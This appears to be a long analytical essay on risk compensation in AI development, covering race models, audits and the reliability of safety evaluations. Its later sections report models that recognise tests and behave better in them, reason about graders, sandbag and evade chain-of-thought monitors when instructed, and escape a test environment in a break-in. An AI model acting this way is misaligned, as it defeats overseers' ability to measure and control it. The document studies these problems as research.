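In the wider research, risk compensation appears in many settings but usually cancels less than half of the direct benefit. No case in the table provides solid evidence of an offset above 100%, which Trammell's model predicts for a developer that would rather have no new system than a catastrophe. But most studies cover activities that were already popular, and his model predicts the worst results when better safety persuades people to take up something they had been avoiding.

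### What makes the effect large or small

How much people gain from taking more risk explains much of the difference in compensation. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while a commuter who drives recklessly gets home a few minutes earlier. Trammell thinks this is largely why compensation is greater in racing than on ordinary roads, where most people already drive about as fast as they would want to.

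People also have to notice the improvement before they compensate for it. Drivers feel ABS working when they brake hard on a wet road, but most never see their airbag inflate. The Oslo researchers expected drivers to compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that only reduce injuries. Consistent with this, taxis with ABS followed other vehicles more closely. They didn't differ in speed, possibly because heavy traffic kept everyone from driving as fast as they liked.

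In the Formula One study, by contrast, drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would be fatal. Both results make sense if people respond to changes in whatever deters them from taking risks. A taxi driver who crashes loses a day's earnings even if nobody is hurt, and an airbag doesn't change that. For a racing driver in the 1960s, the main deterrent was probably fear of dying.

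How quickly people adjust also matters. A driver can change speed in a second, but habits and beliefs change more slowly. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, the change frightened people and motor insurance claims fell by 40%. Claims were back to normal within six weeks, but deaths took up to two years to return to their old level.

### Does risk always return to its old level?

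Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, proposed in 1982 that people fully offset safety improvements by taking more risk. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk, which depends on the advantages and disadvantages of risky and safe behaviour. If the roads get safer, people drive less carefully until their risk is back at the target. The British geographer John Adams compares this to a thermostat keeping a room at a set temperature. In Wilde's theory, only a change in the target, such as one caused by a large insurance discount for drivers without accidents, would make people permanently safer.

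Trammell's developer with k = 0 behaves exactly like this. It uses every gain in safety to increase capability, so the chance of survival never changes. The theory therefore describes something that can happen, and the Swedish figures and skydiving both fit it. Parachutes have become much more reliable, but the death rate per participant has stayed roughly constant, largely because more skydivers now use fast canopies and die in high-speed manoeuvres near the ground.

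Most evidence from the road is against risk compensation as a general law. When Britain was considering a seat-belt law, Adams predicted that extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would soon cancel out the lives saved in cars. Parliament asked for a scientific study, which found two years later that this had not happened. Adams replied that nobody could confidently credit belts with the fall in deaths, because breath tests for alcohol had come in at the same time. But in the United States, road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, and vehicle safety standards accounted for most of the fall. A defender of the theory can always say that Americans' target level of risk must have fallen too, but if death counts are the only way to measure that target, no death rate could prove the theory wrong.

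### How an AI developer compares

The low offset shares for seat belts are weak grounds for expecting a low share in AI. The law made commuters wear seat belts, and they had little to gain from driving faster. An AI developer often builds a safeguard because it wants to release a stronger model, as Anthropic did with its filters for Claude Opus 4. The developer also tests the safeguard and records the results, so it is much more likely than a commuter to notice the improvement and plan around it.

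The racing driver is a closer match for the AI developer, because both compete for large prizes in which a small lead counts for a lot. But a racing driver who crashes may die, while a company that causes a catastrophe does most of the harm to other people. A company with less to lose is less restrained by fear, so better safeguards lead it to add less capability. Its offset share could therefore be lower than the racing driver's, even though its risk is higher with or without those safeguards. This doesn't apply where a regulator or the company's published policy, rather than fear, limits capability.

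Cars and AI also differ in whom the safety measure protects. A seat belt protects the driver, who decides how fast to go, but not pedestrians, so any compensation leaves pedestrians worse off. AI safeguards mostly protect the public, which also bears the added danger. The public as a whole still gains as long as the offset share stays below 100%, although some people may get the protection while others bear the danger. For example, a filter against biological weapons might help a company release a model that is also better at hacking.

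Cohen and Einav inferred how seat belts affected driving from harm to people the belts didn't protect, such as pedestrians. Researchers could run a similar test for AI by measuring harms that a new safeguard doesn't cover, such as fraud committed with a model that has a new biology filter. If the company would not have released the model without the filter, the extra fraud is harm caused by risk compensation.

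Researchers studying AI developers would face the same problem as Cohen and Einav. The developers with the most dangerous models tend to have the strongest safeguards, just as people wear belts more on dangerous roads, so a simple comparison would make safeguards look harmful. Cohen and Einav could compare 50 jurisdictions that passed similar seat belt laws at different times, and New Hampshire, which passed none. AI has only a few leading developers, and they change their models and safeguards together. Nobody can assign safeguards to them at random, as the Munich researchers assigned brakes to taxis.

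Skydiving may be the most useful comparison. Like AI developers, skydivers want performance for its own sake, know their equipment well and choose new equipment deliberately. Their experience shows that informed people can offset almost all of a safety gain over several years without being reckless at any single step. But skydivers mostly risk their own lives, and the sport has enough deaths each year to show whether a new canopy is more dangerous. An AI developer would have to judge the danger from tests, near misses and accidents much smaller than the one it is trying to prevent.

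## How competing developers respond to a gain in safety

The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals, so it weighs only the benefits and risks to itself. Real developers also have to consider their competitors. A company that moves faster than its rivals keeps most of the benefit, but everyone bears the added risk.

Suppose Northfield has two competitors of the same size. Speeding up is worth $3 billion to each of the three companies, because a company that speeds up either pulls ahead or avoids falling behind. A catastrophe would cost each of them $200 billion. What they do depends on how much danger a company adds by speeding up:

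| Danger one company adds by speeding up | Its own expected loss from that danger | What the companies do | Total added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $4 billion | None speeds up | 0 |
| 1 point | $2 billion | All three speed up | 3 points |
| 0.5 points | $1 billion | All three speed up | 1.5 points |

If better safeguards move the industry from the top row to the middle one, total danger rises even though speed has become half as dangerous. No company gains a lead, and each has a new expected loss of $6 billion. If the safeguards move the industry from the middle row to the bottom one, the industry keeps the whole gain in safety because the companies were already racing.

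### A race between three developers

The economist Gan (2026) develops a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each have their own computing power (compute) and decide at the start what share of it to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Spending more compute on capability research shortens the period, but quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace.

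The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. It rises with capability and with how fast capability is growing. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. A developer that advances slowly therefore reaches each level of capability better prepared, but spends more months exposed to the hazard at that level.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys all of them. If there is none, each has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Each developer's expected payoff is

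exp(−(H₁ + H₂ + H₃)/3) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first part is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe. Each H is one developer's hazard added up over the whole period, and dividing by three keeps the industry's total risk the same however many developers share it. T is the number of months the developer takes to finish, and r is the monthly rate at which it discounts later income. The last part contains p, the developer's chance of winning the prize, which depends on how early it finishes compared with the others.

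Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which total hazard would fall if all three developers took a month longer. If only one does, total hazard falls by a third of that. In Gan's calibration, the delay reduces that developer's payoff by 0.25% because its income comes later, and by another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It accepts the delay only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75%, so the value of a month must be at least about 8.3%.

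If a common rule delayed all three together, nobody's chance of winning would change and the full fall in hazard would count. A month of delay would then be worthwhile at a value of just 0.25%. For N developers, the two hurdles are:

- racing: Nr + κ(N − 1)π
- common rule: r

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at one half, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. With three developers, the racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25% plus 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25%, and nearly all of it comes from the contest for the prize.

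| Who sets the speed | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, racing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row maximises the developers' joint profit. It doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the public might prefer an even slower pace.

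### How much of the safety gain the race uses up

Gan then supposes that each month of safety research adds 1.25 times as much knowledge. If the developers kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the chance falls only to 66%.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Research share the developers choose | Actual risk | Offset share |
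|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The developers speed up because better safety research leaves less danger for an extra month of delay to remove. At the old speed, the value of a month is now below the 8.3% hurdle, so each developer gains by going faster until the value returns to 8.3%. At double productivity, they reach the limit on compute before that happens, since safety research takes 5% and capability research can use at most the other 95%. The offset share is therefore lower than in the row above.

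The offset shares are far below the 100% or more that Trammell's unconstrained developer produces, in large part because Gan's developers all finish at the same capability and choose only how soon they get there. Under Gan's formulas, raising research from 50% to 61% of compute brings the finish forward by only about a month. If the developers could also use better safety to go on to a more dangerous system, the offset might be much larger. Gan's model excludes any hazard after the takeoff period ends.

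Gan also raises the share of compute that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. Capability research rises from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Had research stayed at 50%, Gan's formulas imply a risk of about 46%, so the extra research again cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk. With the same 25% for safety under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

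In one of Gan's results, a safety gain slows developers down instead. When safety research is only three-quarters as productive as in the baseline, developers put 95% of their compute into capability, the most they can, and the risk is 89%. They would learn so little by waiting that none of them wants to. Raising productivity to the baseline cuts capability's share to 50% and the risk to 75%. If developers had stayed at 95%, the risk would have fallen only to about 81%, so slowing down made the fall nearly twice as large. In this model, a safety gain speeds up the race only once safety research is already fairly productive.

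These figures depend on a scenario, and nobody has measured its main inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement of what stricter oversight would achieve. Gan also assumes that developers would use half their compute for capability research, then chooses κ to produce that result. Median estimates of the danger from AI in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, at 5% to 10%. Gan repeats the main comparison with a 25% risk at full speed, and a common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8%. However, Gan tests more productive safety research only in the 75% case. The model cannot reproduce the assumed race if the risk is below about 12%.

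The developers in this model also choose their own speed without needing anyone's permission. A reviewer who held speed fixed would preserve the entire safety gain, while one who allowed faster research whenever safety improved might increase the offset. Gan examines this question in a companion paper on risk ceilings.

### When one developer holds back

A developer might choose not to use a safety gain to go faster, or might slow down regardless. Gan calculates the effect of one of the three developers cutting its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set. Its rivals slow down too, from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule would lower the risk to 6%, so one developer slowing down on its own achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

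Gan's results partly support Anthropic's current argument against stopping alone, because the two remaining developers keep racing and still produce a risk above one half. But one company's restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, which is a large reduction. Most of the fall comes from the restrained developer's own work becoming safer. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

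When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times what a company keeps without it, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's baseline, which has three developers, the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a small slowdown by one has no effect on the other two. With two developers, each uses 11% of its compute for capability research, and with four or more, each uses the maximum of 95%.

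Gan finds that complete openness would slow the race even without a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance everyone. In practice, developers release their work late and keep some of it private, and rivals abroad can use what they publish.

### Keeping pace with safety

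In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result with a model of two developers that can change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both developers face the risk of a catastrophe that would end all their profits, and this risk may grow as the more capable developer moves further above the threshold.

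Each developer's profits grow when its own capability rises, at a rate α, and shrink when its rival's rises, at a smaller rate β. The developers may both race at full speed forever, or they may pace, advancing capability more slowly than they could so that safety can keep up. If two developers start level on the threshold and both pace, they advance at speed g and never face any risk.

Fudenberg and Koh ask which of these plans is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing its own plan while the other keeps to its plan. The answer is simplest when the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they face the hazard λ. If both pace, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), with no hazard. Pacing is therefore better for both when

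λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this level, pacing forever cannot be an equilibrium, because either developer would gain by breaking away. Above it, pacing can last, but so can racing, because a developer that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the growth from its own progress and gets nothing in return from the rival. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

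Here is how faster safety progress changes the outcome for α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.3:

| Speed of safety progress, g | Pacing is possible from a hazard of | Racing ends above a hazard of | Outcome at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because a developer that paces no longer gives up much growth. At g = 0.9, a pacing developer moves at nine-tenths of full speed. A developer that switches from racing to pacing because safety research has sped up becomes slower and safer, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

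Once both developers are pacing, all further safety progress turns into capability. If the threshold starts rising at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the developers also advance at 0.9. The risk is zero both before and after the change, so the offset share is undefined, even though the change in capability alone would look like a complete offset. The public gets better AI sooner.

In the middle row, both developers would be better off if they both paced, but they may be stuck racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The leader would do better by pacing only if it expected the rival to pace too. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed, if the hazard starts at zero on the threshold and grows steadily above it. A leader already far above the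 threshold may also lose more than it gains by waiting for safety to catch up.

Pacing also depends on how soon developers can see each other's models. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot observe the model. If g is 0.8 and the delay is six months, a developer that secretly goes at full speed gains 0.2 months of progress on its rival each month, so it is 1.2 months ahead before the rival finds out. The rival can then start racing, but the developer that cheated keeps its lead. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. At high levels it survives any delay, and at low levels it fails however short the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay by tracking models before release.

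### Why the two models disagree

In Gan's model, developers usually speed up when safety research improves, while in Fudenberg and Koh's they may slow down. One reason is that more knowledge shrinks the hazard in Gan's model but never removes it, so developers always accept some danger in exchange for speed. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a certain speed carries no danger, and a developer that exceeds it takes on avoidable risk.

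The models also differ in whether developers can respond to their rivals' choices. Gan's developers choose their research share once, so none of them can promise to go slowly for as long as the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can make that promise. In one version of the model, both go slowly because if either broke away, they would both race from then on.

Real developers change course quickly, as OpenAI did several times in 2026, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption about speed is the more realistic of the two. Their threshold is harder to accept. Everyone in their model knows where it is, but Anthropic often could not tell whether its AI models had passed thresholds it had written itself. There is also little reason to think that any level of safeguards developers use now reduces risk to zero.

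The assumption that the hazard on the threshold is zero matters a great deal for risk compensation. If the hazard there were 2% a year and depended only on the distance between capability and safety, two developers that kept to the threshold would face 2% a year however quickly safety improved. As before, they would use all of the safety progress to increase capability, but now that progress could have reduced a risk, so the offset share would be 100%. Pacing would still be far safer than racing.

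### Helping the safer developer

The discussion so far has assumed that every developer gets the same improvement in safety. But often one company gets more help than the others, for instance because a reviewer allows it to scale first. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that helping the most careful developer can lower safety when that developer is only slightly more careful than its rivals.

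In one model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The more a developer spends on performance relative to its rivals, the more likely it is to win the market. Spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster, which would hurt every developer. Higher performance can make safety harder to achieve. A government, or anyone else who controls the price of compute, can give one developer a discount.

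A large enough discount on compute for one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety instead of performance. A small discount can make a disaster more likely, because the others are still competing. If a careful developer receives it, its less careful rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for that. Giving the discount to the less careful developer can be better, because it then feels less pressure to cut corners and its careful rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

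Whether it is better to help the more careful developer or its rival depends on why that developer is careful. If it is careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, and its rival thinks safety is very easy, helping the careful developer is better, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If it is careful because it would lose more in a disaster, helping its rival is better in many cases. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many combinations of assumptions, but did not prove them. The model also lets developers choose only once.

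Based on these results, the argument that a careful company does good by staying at the front might hold if that company were far ahead or its rivals were far more reckless. But when the leading companies are only a few months apart, a small extra lead for one of them can push the others to cut corners.

Jensen and colleagues also consider what happens when compute becomes cheaper for all developers. If the developers are identical, safety falls when higher performance makes safety sufficiently harder to achieve, and rises otherwise. A cheaper way of monitoring models would have much the same effect, so whether it made the industry safer would depend partly on how much harder the next generation of models is to make safe.

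### A race in the laboratory

The models assume that developers calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a simple race. Participants recruited online were paired, and each played a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

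In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the players split if they were tied.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

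The researchers found no difference in how safely people played at 90% and at 60%, though before collecting data they had predicted safer play at 90%. People's general attitude to risk, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's previous choice predicted them much better. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high in the round after an opponent chose Unsafe as in the round after an opponent chose Safe.

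Position in the race also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, but only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result was barely statistically significant. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, being further ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and say they can't treat them as causal.

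The closest thing in the experiment to a gain in safety is the difference between the 60% and 10% groups, since each unsafe choice carried one-sixth of the risk in the second. The regressions and the researchers' discussion indicate that people chose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10%, although one chart's caption gives the opposite result. An increase would be risk compensation, but it could only have been partial. Even if a player had gone from choosing Unsafe in half of the rounds to choosing it in all of them, the risk of a setback would have fallen from 30% to 10%, an offset share of 20%.

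The setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In a real race, a catastrophe at one company would also hurt the others, so each company has less reason to be careful than these players had. The participants were also ordinary people playing for a few minutes, with no regulators or reputations to worry about. The experiment mainly suggests that a safety improvement may do little to calm a race if people are responding to each other's behaviour instead of to the danger.

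### An accord on audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

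- controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It contains no penalties and does not address how fast the companies may develop their models. Because the accord doesn't restrict scaling, companies don't have to earn permission to scale by passing an audit.

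Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in the model, since each developer would gain as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still make the race safer by getting developers to do more safety work or making that work more effective. But even if the audits led every developer to spend five times as much of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would stay above one half. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

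The accord could also reduce public worry, a possible restraint on companies that the model leaves out. The accord's text says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. If worry has been making companies more cautious, audits that reduce it could lead them to release more. That would be reasonable if the audits had found the models safe, but dangerous if people were reassured mainly because audits were taking place.

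The audits might do more for pacing if competitors learned what the auditors found. The first layer covers models in training, so an outside auditor could know about a new system months before its release. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can collapse if a rival doesn't know about the system during those months. The accord doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results, but it commits them to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that this may raise antitrust concerns even though the standards don't address speed. The signatories write that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such a law would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its own pace.

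## Whether the safety that is demonstrated is the safety that exists

A reviewer has to rely on evidence of safety, but the chance of a catastrophe depends on how safe the system really is. Suppose Northfield's new safeguards lower its risk from 10% to 8%, but a flawed test convinces the reviewer that the risk has fallen to 5%. If capability stayed the same, the public would keep the 2-point reduction whatever the reviewer believed. But under a 10% limit, the reviewer allows a model twice as dangerous, which raises the estimated risk to 10% and the actual risk to 16%. The extra capability adds 8 points of risk, four times the 2 points the safeguards removed, so the offset share is 400% even though nobody broke a rule.

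### When a developer misjudges its own safety

A developer can make the same mistake without any reviewer. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell considers a lab that always thinks its systems are as safe as they would be with twice as much safety work. With k = 0, the lab believes its chance of survival is exp(−C/(2S)), so it chooses C = 2S, where a lab with accurate beliefs would choose C = S. It expects a 37% chance of survival, but the true chance is exp(−2S/S) = exp(−2), or about 14%.

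If the lab thinks its systems are only half as safe as they are, it chooses C = S/2, and survival rises to 61%.

A constant error of this kind doesn't change how the lab responds to further safety work. A lab that always overrates its safety by a factor of two still doubles C whenever S doubles, so survival stays at 14% and the offset share is 100%, just as it is for a lab that knows the truth. A mistake about what one particular safeguard achieved does change the response. Here the lab starts with accurate beliefs, at S = 2 and C = 2, with survival at 37%:

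| True change in S | Change the lab believes in | Capability chosen | Survival | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 3 | 47% | 56% |
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 26% | 172% |
| None | 2 to 4 | 4 | 14% | Undefined |

Trammell therefore advises researchers to prefer, other things equal, safety work that people underrate. The extreme case would be improving safety in secret, but he notes that a lab usually has to know about a method to use it. One commenter drew the opposite lesson from the same reasoning, that it is worth spending time telling people when a project's perceived benefit is much larger than its real one, as in the bottom two rows.

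### Luck at the top of the ranking

Errors in measurement do more damage when a reviewer uses them to choose between developers. Take five developers whose true safety varies around an average of 50, and a test whose random error varies just as much, with a standard deviation of 10 for each. A developer that scores 70 may be unusually safe, or the test may have flattered it. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the expected split depends only on their variances:

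expected true advantage = measured advantage × (variance of true safety ÷ (variance of true safety + variance of error))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the developer that scores 70 has an expected true safety of 60.

On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 66, and the developer with that score will have a true safety of about 58. The safest of the five will have a true safety of about 62 on average, but the reviewer can't tell which one it is. With two developers, the one with the better score is less safe a quarter of the time. A reviewer who lets the top scorer scale the most is therefore rewarding luck as well as safety, and is favoring the developer whose score is most likely to be too high.

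This can also happen inside one company. If Northfield's engineers try ten versions of a filter and submit the one that tested best, its score will probably overstate how well the filter works.

A reviewer who knew how large the error was could count only half of each measured advantage. Averaging four independent tests would cut the variance of the error to a quarter, and the reviewer could then count four-fifths. But repetition reduces only the errors that differ from one test to the next. If a model behaves better in every test than it does with real customers, even the average of a hundred tests will overstate its safety.

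### Models that can tell a test from real use

There is evidence of this kind of shared error. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish testing from deployment and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely in a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that it has become more common for models to do this and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

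In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, reported evaluation awareness rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models reasoned about what the grader would reward, or looked for the files that would score them. Two figures from different models don't establish a trend, and experimental models may differ from the ones companies sell.

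His other finding, which matters more for a reviewer, is that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness that it was in a test, and decreased when they added that awareness. This means the model behaved well in the test partly because it knew it was being tested.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the error in its safety score depends on how often it does so. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises one test in five, the measured rate is 8%, which is a small error. If it recognises nine in ten, the measured rate is 1%, and the reviewer underestimates the problem tenfold. Models also differ in how well they recognise tests, so the model with the best score may simply be the one that recognises them most often.

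Companies and outside evaluators have to assume that their tests would have revealed a serious problem if there were one. Redwood Research calls such assumptions reliability claims and argues that the present evidence for them is not strong. That evidence includes tests of models' capabilities and auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. Anthropic relied on such a claim when it concluded, with only moderate confidence, that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. METR relied on similar claims in its first report on risks across the industry.

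### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reviewers can read it for signs that a model is hiding something, which partly remedies evaluation awareness. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well this works.

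OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's researchers instructed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without their noticing, and could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks undetected. They found no sign that it was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

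OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

I'm not sure how much weight to give that figure. If the monitoring caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean no improvement. Those percentages are invented, and the true change in the catch rate may be much smaller. OpenAI's evidence of evasion also comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, which is different from a model hiding things on its own initiative. Still, a reviewer who looks only at the number of flags will see a large gain in safety, when part of the drop could come from monitoring that catches less. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't rely on reading the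 chain of thought.

### Tests that reached real systems

The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of measurement as well as of security. A sealed test environment is a safeguard, and OpenAI's was weaker than the company thought. The mistake harmed another company before OpenAI had released anything or a reviewer had approved anything.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions that followed, including one about an Australian government website that AI agents had hacked. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that count yet, and the incidents could range from minor lapses to serious breaches.

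OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in. An accident outside a company can correct overconfidence that its internal tests missed, but only after someone has been harmed.

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Even a perfect test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent it. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs and how staff respond to a warning. Permission to scale based on tests of the finished model does not account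 for harm before release or for these outside factors.

### What outside auditors can check

Defenders of conditional scaling can accept all of this and argue for better evidence. The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It calls for independent experts with secure access to confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions.

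They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The first level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, which they set as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential access and relies less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Neither of the top two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so audits today are better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

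Outside review can also catch honest mistakes. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. To reach this view, METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The finding meant that the report had not shown the risk to be low, not that the risk was high, and a reviewer deciding on an allowance needs to be able to tell the difference.

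METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further. Each participating company shared its most capable internal model, with its unedited chains of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a model is being released. The companies approved which confidential facts METR could publish, so readers have to trust METR that nothing important is missing.

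Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. A company that consults five auditors and publishes only the most positive report has picked the one with the largest error in its favour. They also call for auditors to disclose financial ties, and for a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry.

They also argue that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Each finding should therefore state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. If Northfield uses last spring's audit to justify this autumn's larger model, it is relying on an audit of a system that no longer exists. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are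 evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, which would shorten the useful life of every finding.

### OpenAI lets assessors in

OpenAI has begun to try some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work with its internal models and systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) looked at the terms, and together with ITPro's account it gives this picture:

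| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects which staff it may talk to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
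| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix faults | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

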